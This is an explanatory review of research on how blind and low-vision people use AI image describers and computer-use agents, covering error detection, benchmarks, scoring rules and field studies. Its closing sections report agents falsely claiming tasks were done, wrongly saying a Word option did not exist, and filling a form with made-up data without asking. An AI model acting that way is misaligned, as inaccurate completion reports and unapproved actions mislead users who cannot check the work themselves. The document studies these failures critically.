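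For captions that fitted the tweet, the doubtful wording did not reduce trust, and it slightly raised the helpfulness rating, from 3.8 to 4.0 (r = 0.12). MacLeod and colleagues call this pattern ideal, because people relied less on the suspicious captions and more on the others. But two of the four captions that fitted were wrong. One tweet asked for wildlife photos, and the caption described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. Another caption mentioned broccoli when the picture showed a plate of pasta with pesto. The doubtful wording therefore helped people act on a mismatch they could already hear between caption and tweet, but it did not help them notice errors in captions that fitted.

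There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The effect sizes are consistent with an analysis that treated four ratings from each of 100 people as 400 independent ratings, which makes a finding look more certain than it is. The wordings also differed in strength. At the lowest confidence level, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is." Because every group heard some statement of confidence, the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than none.

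Such wording is only as reliable as the confidence score behind it. The software was 98% confident that a photo of an alligator crossing a golf course showed a horse, so some people heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this." Newer models can have the same problem. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on photos that were far too dark. One model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22% and the other's from 97% to 42%, but their confidence scores barely changed. A blind person may not know that the lights are off, so a high confidence rating could lead them to trust a wrong description.

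### Half of the errors, twice

For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri sent 15 packaged products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. After hearing a list of the products, participants picked one up at random, photographed it with an app called URCam, listened to the label it gave, and said whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were. Once they had done this for all 15 products, they repeated the task.

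URCam's labels were right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong ones. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, which is not a significant difference. The rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

Someone who rejected half of the labels at random would also catch half of the errors, but would reject half of the correct labels too. Participants rejected fewer than 4% of the correct labels, so they could tell good labels from bad to some extent, and their mistakes were mostly accepting wrong labels. They were certain or very certain about 84% of the wrong labels they accepted, compared with 90% of the correct ones. Eight of the 12 participants did not think it was hard to identify errors.

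Participants tended to miss errors involving products with the same shape, texture and weight, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. They could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth moves more freely in its container. Products that look alike on camera often feel alike too, so touch is likely to fail to distinguish many of the same products that the app confuses.

One participant caught a mistake because URCam identified two cans of sparkling water as apricot, and the list included only one. The participant would not have had this clue in a kitchen where nobody had read out a list, so the task was in one respect easier than real life.

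In the second round, participants decided faster, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but were less certain, partly because URCam had given the same product different names. As Hong and Kacorri describe the task, nobody told participants which of their judgments were right, so they had little to learn from. People who use an app for months and sometimes discover its mistakes might get better at judging its descriptions.

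URCam also answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low. This happened in about eight of the 30 trials, and participants usually turned the product around and tried again. About a quarter of the labels it eventually gave were wrong, so an app that abstains this way can still leave users with many errors to catch.

Blind people may miss errors because they have nothing to compare an answer with. That would affect anyone, so it would be a mistake to conclude that blind people are unusually trusting. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier study of speech recognition, with 12 blind and 12 sighted participants, in which people without visual cues missed more than half of the errors.

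### How many answers mislead

The harm from errors depends on how often an app is wrong and how often its user notices. Suppose an app answers 100 questions and 25 of the answers are wrong. If the user catches half of the errors, 12 or 13 wrong answers get through. If the user also believes all 75 correct answers, about one in seven of the answers they believe is false.

The number of misleading answers is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share of them that the user misses. The table gives the result for other rates.

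| Wrong answers per 100 | User catches 20% | User catches 50% | User catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 46 | 37 | 23 | 9 |

Halving the number of wrong answers helps as much as halving the share that users miss. If 10 of every 100 answers were wrong, even a user who caught none of them would believe fewer wrong answers than the user in the first example.

Both rates in that example are close to what Hong and Kacorri measured with URCam. VisionPal, the app in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, was also wrong in about a quarter of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 46% of those about text. Nobody has measured what share of VisionPal's errors its users caught, so how often it misled them is unknown. An estimate of 12 or 13 times in every 100 answers would combine VisionPal's error rate with a detection rate from a different task.

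People probably caught fewer than half of the errors about small print, because they can't feel a dose or a cooking temperature and had no list of possible answers. If they caught only a fifth of the errors about text, 37 of every 100 answers about text would have misled them. But a full sentence can contain clues that a one-word label lacks, which might have helped them catch errors on other questions.

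### Exploring a picture by touch

Researchers have also tried giving people more information to check a caption against, as in ImageExplorer, an app for exploring a photo by touch. According to the University of Michigan, which lists the app among its inventions, users can open a second layer with the parts of an object. Audio cues guide them, and the app tracks what they have explored so that they don't miss anything. A user who heard that a man was skateboarding could search the picture by touch for the skateboard and become suspicious if they found only a stage.

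*Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) cites the original 2022 study of ImageExplorer as evidence that this kind of exploration made blind participants more skeptical of AI errors. That is encouraging, but skepticism toward wrong captions helps only if people still believe the correct ones. The university also promises "independent verification of captions," which is an overstatement. Software identifies the objects in the layers too, so it could mistake a microphone stand for a skateboard in both the caption and the layers.

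Exploring a picture also takes longer than listening to a sentence about it, and the user has to remember where things were. After the researchers released ImageExplorer to the public, 371 people uploaded 651 images in a year, an average of fewer than two each, so few people seem to have used it regularly.

Touch is a better check on AI descriptions when it gives people information that isn't another AI description. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents TouchingSpace, a system that turns a laptop's trackpad into a map of a neighborhood. A hum grows louder as the user's finger approaches a place, and the trackpad vibrates when the finger reaches it. Users can also ask an AI model questions. If the answer is that the theater is to the northeast, they can check by moving a finger that way. A blind co-designer, who worked on the system for fourteen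 months, had asked for maps they could touch after walking around a familiar campus with Google's Gemini Live and getting "totally disoriented."

The 14 blind and low-vision people who tried TouchingSpace checked spoken directions by touch, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers the participants caught. In tests before the study, 83% of the model's answers matched the map, and at least 95% did for direction and distance. Those were also the easiest answers to check by touch, so users could most easily check the answers that were least likely to be wrong. The answers and the map also use the same geographic data, so if the data put a theater on the wrong street, a user who checked the answer by touch would find the same mistake on the map.

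### Showing where models disagree

Blind users already compare descriptions from different apps to see whether they agree. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that makes the comparison for them. It sends a photo three times to each of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gets nine descriptions. Another model then combines these into one long description, with alternatives such as "red or pink," and writes a shorter summary of where the nine agree and disagree.

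Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the tool on nine images that the researchers chose for their difficulty, such as a map, a graph and a photo of medication. Participants read a single description for three of the images, all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined versions for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. The table gives totals for all participants, excluding irrelevant remarks and comments about opinions.

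| | One description | List of nine | Combined versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating for reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The share of flags in the table that were justified rose from 78% with one description to 88% with the combined versions, so the tool did more than make people distrust everything. This is the best evidence so far that a tool can help blind users tell accurate claims from wrong ones.

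The experiment is weaker evidence about how many errors blind users catch. Chen and colleagues report that participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined versions, counting opinions and other comments. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find, and some of the errors they flagged would not have appeared in a single description.

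The fall in trust is also hard to interpret, although lower trust was justified for these images. Before the test, participants rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7, yet they rated a single description of a deliberately difficult image at 5.78. One participant considered the description of a graph very reliable because it didn't contain "perhaps" or "there may be," even though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. But the study included no set of easy images, so it can't show whether people would still trust a good description of a simple photo after reading nine versions of it.

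Participants relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which prompted 112 of the 118 flags with the combined versions. This sometimes misled them, as when one person flagged a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Trusting a false statement because the models agree on it is more dangerous. Another participant felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on, and this method would make a shared error more convincing.

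Listening to nine descriptions would take nine minutes at an ordinary speaking pace if each were 160 words long, about what Be My AI typically gives in a whole conversation. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much because they had to remember each description while listening to the next. People did not flag significantly more with the combined versions than with the list, but the combined versions were easier to use, and 11 participants liked the short summary best. A few still found the long combined description overwhelming.

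Liu and colleagues cite research in which crowdworkers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. Chen's participants may have liked their tool more because it saved them a comparison they already made by hand. It also worked well alongside their other skills. One man said that if two models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, he could hold the bottle to find out which model to doubt.

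### Stakes and alternatives

Participants in all these error-spotting tasks knew that some descriptions would be wrong, and in two of the studies, looking for mistakes was all they had to do. People probably catch fewer errors at home than in an experiment because they are also thinking about other things, such as making dinner.

Real stakes could have the opposite effect, because people take more care when they have to act on an answer. Nobody in these studies had to swallow a pill or serve a meal based on one. Some participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, for example, left medication to sighted helpers. Taking more care may not help much with errors that nobody can feel or hear, and it mainly helps people who can ask somebody else.

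Rejecting an answer also has few consequences in an experiment. A participant who said URCam's label was wrong went on to the next product. At home, rejecting the label leaves the person with an unidentified can, so if nobody is around to look at it, they may decide to believe a label they half doubt. This would look like overtrust to an observer, although it might be the best choice available.

The same problem limits tools that make users doubt a description. One of Chen's participants wanted to use the tool to follow the path of an approaching tornado. If the models gave different paths, she would know not to rely on any one of them, but she would still have to decide whether to take shelter.

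## Tests of models on blind people's photos and questions

How often an app misleads people depends partly on how often it is wrong. Researchers can measure its error rate without any users by running the app's model on photos whose contents somebody has already checked. In one such test, the best of four models correctly named 98% of the products in blind people's clear photos, but only 75% of those in blurred, tilted or badly framed ones.

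### From an app to a dataset

Many of these photos come from VizWiz, an app that sent blind people's questions to crowd workers. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) reports a one-week trial with 11 blind iPhone users, who asked 82 questions. The photos contained the answers to 55 of them. Most of the other photos were too blurry (17) or too dark (9). When one user asked about the temperature setting on an oven, the first worker thought it looked like 425 degrees but found the picture hard to see. The next two answered 400 and 450.

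The app was released to the public in 2011, and over four years 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) made a dataset from the questions of users who had agreed to share them. Crowd workers transcribed the spoken questions so that nobody could recognize a voice, and reviewers removed anything that might identify a person. That left 31,173 questions. For each question, ten workers in the United States then either gave a short answer or marked it as impossible to answer. Gurari and colleagues wanted these answers to represent "common sense from sighted people."

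The VizWiz paper compared its dataset with 14 earlier ones, which used photos from the web or other image collections, or computer-generated pictures. VizWiz has many photos of a kind that people seldom upload, such as one that shows half a can, sideways and out of focus. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the workers considered the question impossible to answer. The questions were also less tidy, because people spoke them and the recording sometimes started late, as in "oven set to thanks?"

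Models trained on ordinary pictures scored about 14% on VizWiz, and about 47% after training on VizWiz itself. People scored 75%. Under the usual rule, an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten workers who answered the question gave the same one. The models trained on ordinary pictures did badly partly because they could choose only among the 3,000 most common answers in an ordinary dataset, and only 824 of those were among the 3,000 most common in VizWiz.

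The privacy review was necessary, but it removed prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, which are among the things it is most important for a blind person to have read correctly. A good score on VizWiz therefore doesn't show that a model can read a bank statement. The photos also come from phones that are now more than ten years old. Participants in the 2010 trial often blamed the iPhone's camera for their bad pictures. Newer cameras probably produce fewer dark and blurry photos, but they don't help much when half of the label is outside the frame.

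### Naming products in flawed photos

Garg and colleagues, who also ran the survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, used VizWiz photos to measure how much these flaws matter. They selected 729 clear photos of products and 1,130 with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Researchers labeled each photo with the product, brand and variety (for example, chewy candy from Lemonhead & Friends), and a second researcher checked every label.

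Four models then described all the photos. Researchers read the 7,436 captions without knowing which model wrote each one, and accepted a caption only if it gave all the labeled details correctly. They allowed small spelling mistakes but rejected captions with errors such as "grilled chicken" for fried chicken.

| Model | Clear photos | Photos with one flaw | Photos with several flaws | All flawed photos |
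|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% | 36.1% |

Llama and Molmo are open models, which people can run on their own computers without sending photos to a company. That would suit users who worry about data privacy, but the models would make far more mistakes on flawed photos.

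Garg and colleagues report that blur cut the odds of a correct caption, meaning the ratio of correct captions to incorrect ones, by 88%. In their statistical model, blur alone lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy on an ordinary package from about 97% to 82%. Bad framing had a slightly smaller effect, and rotation a smaller one still. These flaws affected fine print more than logos, so a model could often recognize a brand but not the flavor. All four models failed to identify a box of the cough medicine Mucinex when it was blurry, on its side and missing half of its first letter, although the rest of the label was in the picture.

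The researchers excluded photos in which they could not identify the product themselves, so a sighted helper could have named nearly everything in the test. GPT-4.1 still failed on a quarter of the flawed photos. The photography only partly explains these failures, and blind users who blame theirs for every wrong answer are too hard on themselves.

The accuracy a user would experience depends on how many of their photos have flaws, so it would be neither 98% nor 75%. Early in the selection, before the researchers picked out the products, flawed photos outnumbered clear ones about two to one. With that mix, GPT-4.1 would name about 83% of products correctly. The true figure for VizWiz could be higher or lower, because Garg and colleagues dropped photos whose quality was disputed and those too poor for most people to describe.

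A caption could also fail this test without being misleading. "A can of beans" failed if the label gave the kind of beans. A caption with the wrong brand failed too, and that error is harder for a user to notice. Molmo, for example, described a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic, a different brand, apparently because it had read the word "organics." The models were prompted to avoid vague language, which may have led to more guesses like this.

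### Why matching words is not enough

Researchers usually score captions automatically because reading thousands of them is slow. Many common metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare a caption with one a person wrote and reward shared words and phrases. Garg and colleagues tried the existing VizWiz captions and metrics before building their own test, and concluded that a caption with a serious mistake could still score well.

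To see how this happens, suppose a person described a photo as "a can of sliced pears on a white counter," and the score is the share of a model's words that also appear in that description.

| Model's caption | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A can of sliced peaches on a white counter | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Del Monte pears in juice | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The caption with the wrong fruit scores much higher, though it would be the dangerous one for the survey respondent whose husband is allergic to peaches. Real metrics are more elaborate. Some give extra weight to rare words, and others compare meanings instead of spellings, but pears and peaches are also fairly close in meaning. The human description can also be wrong. Garg and colleagues found that crowd workers did not always identify the product correctly, so a model's correct caption could get a lower score.

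Metrics that compare a caption with the photo can still fail to measure what a user needs. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) used one that estimates how well a caption fits both the photo and the human descriptions. They then read 100 captions from each of the two models that did best on photos with cultural content. About a third were accurate but generic, leaving out names, symbols or foreign text. One caption in the study described "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight." The coin was a South Korean 500 won piece, and a blind person holding it would probably want to know its value.

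A language model could also mark the captions. Garg and colleagues decided against this because the model may be too lenient about small differences, such as the one between Coke Zero and Diet Coke.

### Braille, languages and a liquid level indicator

Karamolegkou and colleagues, at Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt universities, based their tests on a questionnaire answered by 106 people from the paid survey site Prolific. Respondents complained most about inaccurate answers, and also mentioned handwriting, braille, currency and assistants that did not speak their language. The researchers turned these responses into five tasks: describing photos, answering questions about photos, reading braille, recognizing objects in videos, and answering questions about videos. They left out outdoor navigation, on which respondents were divided.

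The paper reports results for twelve openly available models, though Hildebrandt gives the number as 13. Not every model attempted every task.

Seven of the eight models tested on braille could hardly read it. They scored between 2 and 10 out of 100 for matching the characters of the original English, while the eighth, Qwen2-VL, scored 74. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2, one of the seven, on braille sentences. Its score rose from under 9 to about 85, with most of the improvement in the first 30,000 examples. The models evidently could have learned braille but had not been trained on enough of it. The test used braille that a computer had drawn and then distorted. Real braille is raised dots, usually on paper of the same color, which a camera can detect only from light and shadow, so a model that reads drawn braille might still fail on a photo of a page.

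The researchers also translated 500 VizWiz questions and their answers into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL did best on the translated questions, with 45% accuracy, down from 62% on the original English set. PaliGemma had the highest English score, 76%, but fell to 17%. Its English score was partly due to its training on VizWiz data, and it often replied in English even when the question was in another language.

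Translation errors in the test account for some of the drop. People who checked 1,540 of the machine-translated items found errors in 257, often because the software had translated a brand name such as Diet Coke into ordinary words. A model that read the can correctly could then be marked wrong. These errors might explain a few points of the difference, but they can hardly explain PaliGemma's very large drop.

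The video tasks used recordings that blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among seven models. Another language model did the scoring.

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Naming an everyday object | 52–70% |
| Naming an assistive device | 21–44% |
| Answering a question about color, shape or number | 56–78% |
| Answering a question about position | 46–64% |
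| Recognizing that the video does not contain the answer | 8–18% |

One of the devices was a liquid level indicator, which sits on the rim of a cup and signals when the drink is near the top. A model called it a measuring cup. Sighted people rarely photograph these devices, so few appear in training data, and a sighted test writer might not think to include one. This test included them because blind people had filmed them, which is a good argument for asking blind people what belongs in a test. A language model drafted the questions for this task, and the researchers reviewed them.

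### Questions the picture cannot answer

The lowest scores came from 294 questions about things the videos did not show. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon," although the video did not show enough to tell. Karamolegkou and colleagues consider this the most worrying result, because the models gave definite answers instead of responding that the videos didn't show enough.

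The scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The instructions for writing these questions include "Is there an X in the image?" as an example, with "not enough information" as the only correct answer. A model that replied "no" would fail, although that is a sensible reply if X isn't in the picture. Elsewhere in the instructions, "no" is an acceptable answer to whether there are any mangoes next to a toy. Which reply is better depends on whether the user is asking about the picture or the room, and the woman who photographed a chapel to find out whether anyone was inside needed to know about the room.

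The original prompt also did not tell the models that they could answer "not enough information." When the researchers added this, every model improved on the impossible questions, but most still got half or fewer right. Two models, MiniCPM-V and Phi-3.5, improved greatly but also began to decline questions they could have answered. An app maker who adds such an instruction to reduce guessing could therefore end up with an assistant that declines too often.

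### What a wrong answer costs

The scoring rule determines whether an assistant that declines when unsure is judged better than one that guesses. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about medicine labels. One always answers, and the other declines when it is unsure.

| | Always answers | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
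| Declined | 0 | 25 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses nothing | 70 | 65 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 1 point | 40 | 55 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 9 points | −200 | −25 |

In Garg and colleagues' test, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. This scoring suits their purpose, since every photo had an answer that a person could find, but a developer who trained a model to maximize that score would be training it to guess.

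If a wrong answer loses *p* points, the two models score 70 − 30*p* and 65 − 10*p*, which are equal when *p* is 0.25. The cautious model is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

The same reasoning applies to whether a model should answer a single question. If it has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points on average. Declining earns nothing, so the model should answer when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% likely.

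Declining also burdens the user, who must take another photo, find somebody to ask or go without. If declining loses *d* points, the model should answer when *c* is greater than (*p* − *d*)/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. A person who lives alone might therefore reasonably want the model to guess more often than someone with a sighted partner in the next room would.

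The right values of *p* and *d* can't be determined from a photo alone. Mixing up Coke and Pepsi might deserve a penalty close to zero, and mixing up two doses of a heart medicine a very large one. A benchmark that scores both errors the same way treats them as equally harmful, even if its makers chose the rule only because it was simple. Blind people are well placed to decide these values.

Bigham and colleagues counted a crowd worker's first reply as correct if it answered the question or accurately explained why the photo made that impossible. By this rule, 71 of the 82 first replies (87%) were correct. Only 55 of the photos contained an answer, so at least 16 of the 71 must have been explanations such as "This image is too blurry." A rule that counted only answers would have marked those explanations as wrong and given the workers a score of 67% at most.

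The choice of questions can matter as much as the penalty. On the video questions about appearance and position, the model LLaVA-Video averaged 71% and MiniCPM-V 66%. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave the unanswerable questions equal weight, and both models scored about 50% overall. Without those questions, which most older datasets left out, LLaVA-Video would have looked clearly better, even though it scored lowest of all the models at recognizing that it could not answer.

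### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and the models in the Copenhagen study are old by late-2026 standards, and current models would probably do better on the same photos. It is hard to infer how much better from newer vision tests, because these mostly use other pictures.

Some newer results are very good. *FlowBench* (2026) tests models on questions about distances and positions in a scene. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of the questions about which objects were closer or further left, compared with 87% for people. Its lead was larger on questions about how many objects were near something, at 86% to 71%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. However, position was a weak point for the models in the Copenhagen study.

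Reliability has improved less than these scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 problems that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a problem, the average was 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

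Kelly and colleagues built the test from problems that at least one model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. But the gap between 97% and 86% matters to someone who uses an app every day. A user who gets a correct answer about one can of soup will expect a correct answer about the next, and the model may get it wrong.

Models still have difficulty reading text in some tests. The best score for recognizing text in *HumanSightBench* (2026) was 45%, though the score depends on how hard the chosen pictures are and doesn't show how often models misread labels in general. For blind users, a more useful result is that models often fail on the same pictures. On 37% of the text problems and 62% of the counting problems, all eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra failed in all three attempts. On those problems, someone who checked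 one app's answer with a second app would not have got the right answer from either.

A model that can't read a label could still be safe to use if it could detect that it couldn't. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models two examples of a particular kind of question and had them predict how many of 100 new questions of that kind they would answer correctly. The average prediction was 84.5% when the model had answered both examples correctly and 84.2% when it had answered both wrong. Models might make better predictions about a single photo than about a kind of question. But a penalty for wrong answers makes a model more careful only if it can predict to some extent when it is likely to be wrong, and these models showed almost no ability to do that.

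## Field studies of agents that operate a computer for blind users

A model that cannot predict its own mistakes can do more harm when it also clicks and types. Two research groups have given blind people computer-use agents for their own tasks. In the longer study, the best model completed about half the commands. In the other, the agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly.

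### How an agent works, and why it is hard to supervise

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes OLLA, an agent the team built for blind users of Windows. The user presses a keyboard shortcut and gives a command, such as making the page margins narrow. OLLA takes a screenshot and collects the interface tree, which lists the name, type and position of each button, menu and text field on the screen. It sends both to an AI model with the command and a record of recent steps. The model returns one action, such as clicking the button named "Margins," and OLLA carries it out. OLLA then captures the screen again and repeats these steps until the model signals that the task is done.

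Screen readers use the same kind of tree as these agents, so a badly labeled app can cause trouble for both. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined two collections of Android screens used to train agents. In the 2017 collection, 18% of the elements that needed a description had one, compared with 57% in the 2024 collection. The collections cover different apps, so this doesn't show that labeling has improved. Even in the newer collection, only 27% of the controls for entering information had a description. Screenshots can make up for some missing descriptions, because a model may recognize a magnifying glass as a search button.

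A sighted person can watch the pointer and stop the agent if it opens the wrong menu. Most agents give screen-reader users much less information about what they are doing. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a computer engineer with very low vision using Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in May 2026. During a long delay, he knew Comet was still working partly because he could just see a colored animation on the screen. Comet also filled in a form with made-up data without asking him, and chose a product option without telling him there was a choice. He remained optimistic about such browsers, but he was one person, with technical expertise and some sight.

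Starting an agent can be difficult too. iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI's New Atlas Browser on Mac* found unlabeled buttons next to options such as "Agent Mode." In July 2026 a ChatGPT subscriber complained in a forum post, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, that screen-reader users could no longer access several major features.

Sakib and colleagues point out that an agent's mistake in the second of ten steps can affect every later step before the user hears anything. People who check a description by taking three more photos have no similar way to check a form the agent has already sent.

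### Eight people and 1,258 commands

Kodandaram and colleagues gave OLLA to eight blind screen-reader users, aged 24 to 68, for three weeks. OLLA gave audio feedback after each action, which made it easier to follow than most agents. Participants installed it on their own computers, and the researchers encouraged them to give it at least ten commands a day. Participants gave 1,258 commands across 12 applications, about a quarter of them for editing documents. The researchers worked out which steps each command required and compared those steps with a record of what the agent did.

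OLLA used GPT-5 during the three weeks. Afterward the researchers ran the same commands with four other models.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 661 (52.5%) | 431 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 610 (48.5%) | 429 | 219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 552 (43.9%) | 439 | 267 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 501 (39.8%) | 430 | 327 |
| Qwen3-VL | 477 (37.9%) | 419 | 362 |

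GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance, and the comparison was slightly uneven. GPT-5 had to work on participants' computers in whatever state they were in, while the other models began each command in a freshly opened application. But some participants stopped giving OLLA the kinds of task it kept failing, so the commands were skewed toward tasks GPT-5 could do.

When GPT-5 completed only part of a command, it carried out 68% of the necessary steps on average. The user then has to find out which part of the document changed, which makes the partial work less useful.

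GPT-5 did best when a command matched a visible button, such as one for changing the font. It had more trouble when it had to find a hidden control or keep track of several requirements. It completed 65% of the commands in Calculator and 35% of those in OneNote. All five models are older than the best ones now available, which would probably complete more.

### Where the agents went wrong

GPT-5 failed to complete 597 commands. The table shows how many of them each kind of failure affected. Some commands failed in several ways, so they count more than once. The examples may come from other models.

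| What went wrong | GPT-5 commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to use a control that was not there | 147 | Looked for Word's password protection under the Home tab instead of Review |
| Missed an option behind another menu | 128 | Reported that Word had no option for custom margins |
| Followed a familiar procedure that did not fit the screen | 102 | Went to the Review tab to insert a comment, when the button was under Home |
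| Forgot part of the request | 89 | Changed the font to Arial but not the size to 14 |
| Did not recognize when to stop | 76 | Kept adding new sheets to an Excel workbook |
| Chose a default instead of what the user wanted | 68 | Picked the first pie chart in the menu when the user had asked for a 3D one |
| Lost track of earlier steps | 61 | Added a sheet in Excel and could not find the way back to the previous one |
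| Failed to carry work between applications | 44 | Copied a chart in Excel but did not paste it into Word |
| Got a formula or cell range wrong | 35 | Wrote an incomplete formula for the average of cells B2 to B10 |
| Left out the final step | Not given | Chose to export a file as a PDF but never clicked Save |

Several of these mistakes happened because the model relied on what it had learned about a program instead of what was on the screen. Microsoft's instructions place the comment button under Review, and the agent followed them even though the interface tree showed the button under Home. Participants' requests for unusual settings caused trouble for a similar reason. The agent could set narrow margins, which are in the Margins menu, but custom margins require opening another dialog and filling in several fields.

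### False reports of absence and completion

When the agent failed to set the custom margins, it falsely told the user that Word had no such option. A sighted user could open the menu and find it. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Struggle to Success* that screen-reader users are often unsure whether something is missing from a program or only hard to reach. The agent's report would wrongly convince them that the option was missing, and they might stop looking.

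The agent had not checked enough to say "Word has no such option." It would have been honest to say "I looked in the Margins menu and didn't find it," which would also have told the user where to look next. Nothing in the study suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone, but honesty also requires an assistant not to claim more than it has checked. This matters most to people who can't check for themselves.

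False reports of completion cause similar problems. OLLA gave audio feedback when the model judged that a task was complete, so if the model was wrong, the user heard confirmation of a task that wasn't finished. Someone whose PDF was never saved might find out only when they tried to attach it to a job application.

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an agent wrongly reported that it had completed a task. For a week, four blind or low-vision people used a version of TaxyAI, an open-source agent that works in a web browser. They gave it 576 feasible commands on 40 websites and online applications. It reported completing 484 of these, but the researchers found that it had completed only 189 of those 484 (39%) correctly.

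The other 295 varied in how wrong they were. In 113 cases, the agent had clearly failed, for instance by adding an item to the cart as the cheapest without sorting by price. In 107, the user had left out a detail such as a travel date, and the agent left the field blank or kept the default. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the command, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. If someone asks for the cheapest sparkling water and three flavors cost the same, buying any of them arguably meets the request. The share of false reports was therefore between 23% and 61%, depending on how many cases in the last two groups count as failures.

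Participants rarely noticed that the agent had given them no choice. Peng and colleagues interviewed them about a few of their tasks, and in 95% of the cases with several valid options, participants had not known there were other options.

Even so, an agent that makes many mistakes can be better than a screen reader alone. Participants completed 40% of the tasks from the interviews with the agent and 25% with only a screen reader, and they worked about five times faster with the agent. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 blind and low-vision people also had more success with a conversational browsing prototype than with screen readers.

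### Pausing for the user's choice

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that stops when it reaches a decision that belongs to the user. At each step, its model asks itself whether several options fit the command and whether the user has left out anything important. What it does next depends on the answers:

1. If it still has to do something that the choice depends on, such as sorting by price, it does that first.
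2. If there is a choice to make and it has enough details for the user to decide, it pauses and asks.
3. If there is a choice but it lacks the details, it collects them.
4. If there is no choice to make, it carries on.

If a user asked for the cheapest sparkling water, Morae would sort the products by price, find that several cost the same, and note their flavors and ratings. It would then pause and present the options as buttons or text fields that work with a screen reader.

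The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study. Half of the tasks required a pause, and success on those meant pausing at the right step. They compared Morae with Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in 2025, and with a simpler agent that relied only on an instruction to pause when the user's preference was unclear.

| Agent | Tasks that required a pause | Other tasks | All tasks |
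|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Agent with a simple instruction to pause | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |

Adding "ask if you're unsure" to an agent's instructions may therefore achieve little, at least with a model as old as GPT-4o, which both Morae and the simpler agent used.

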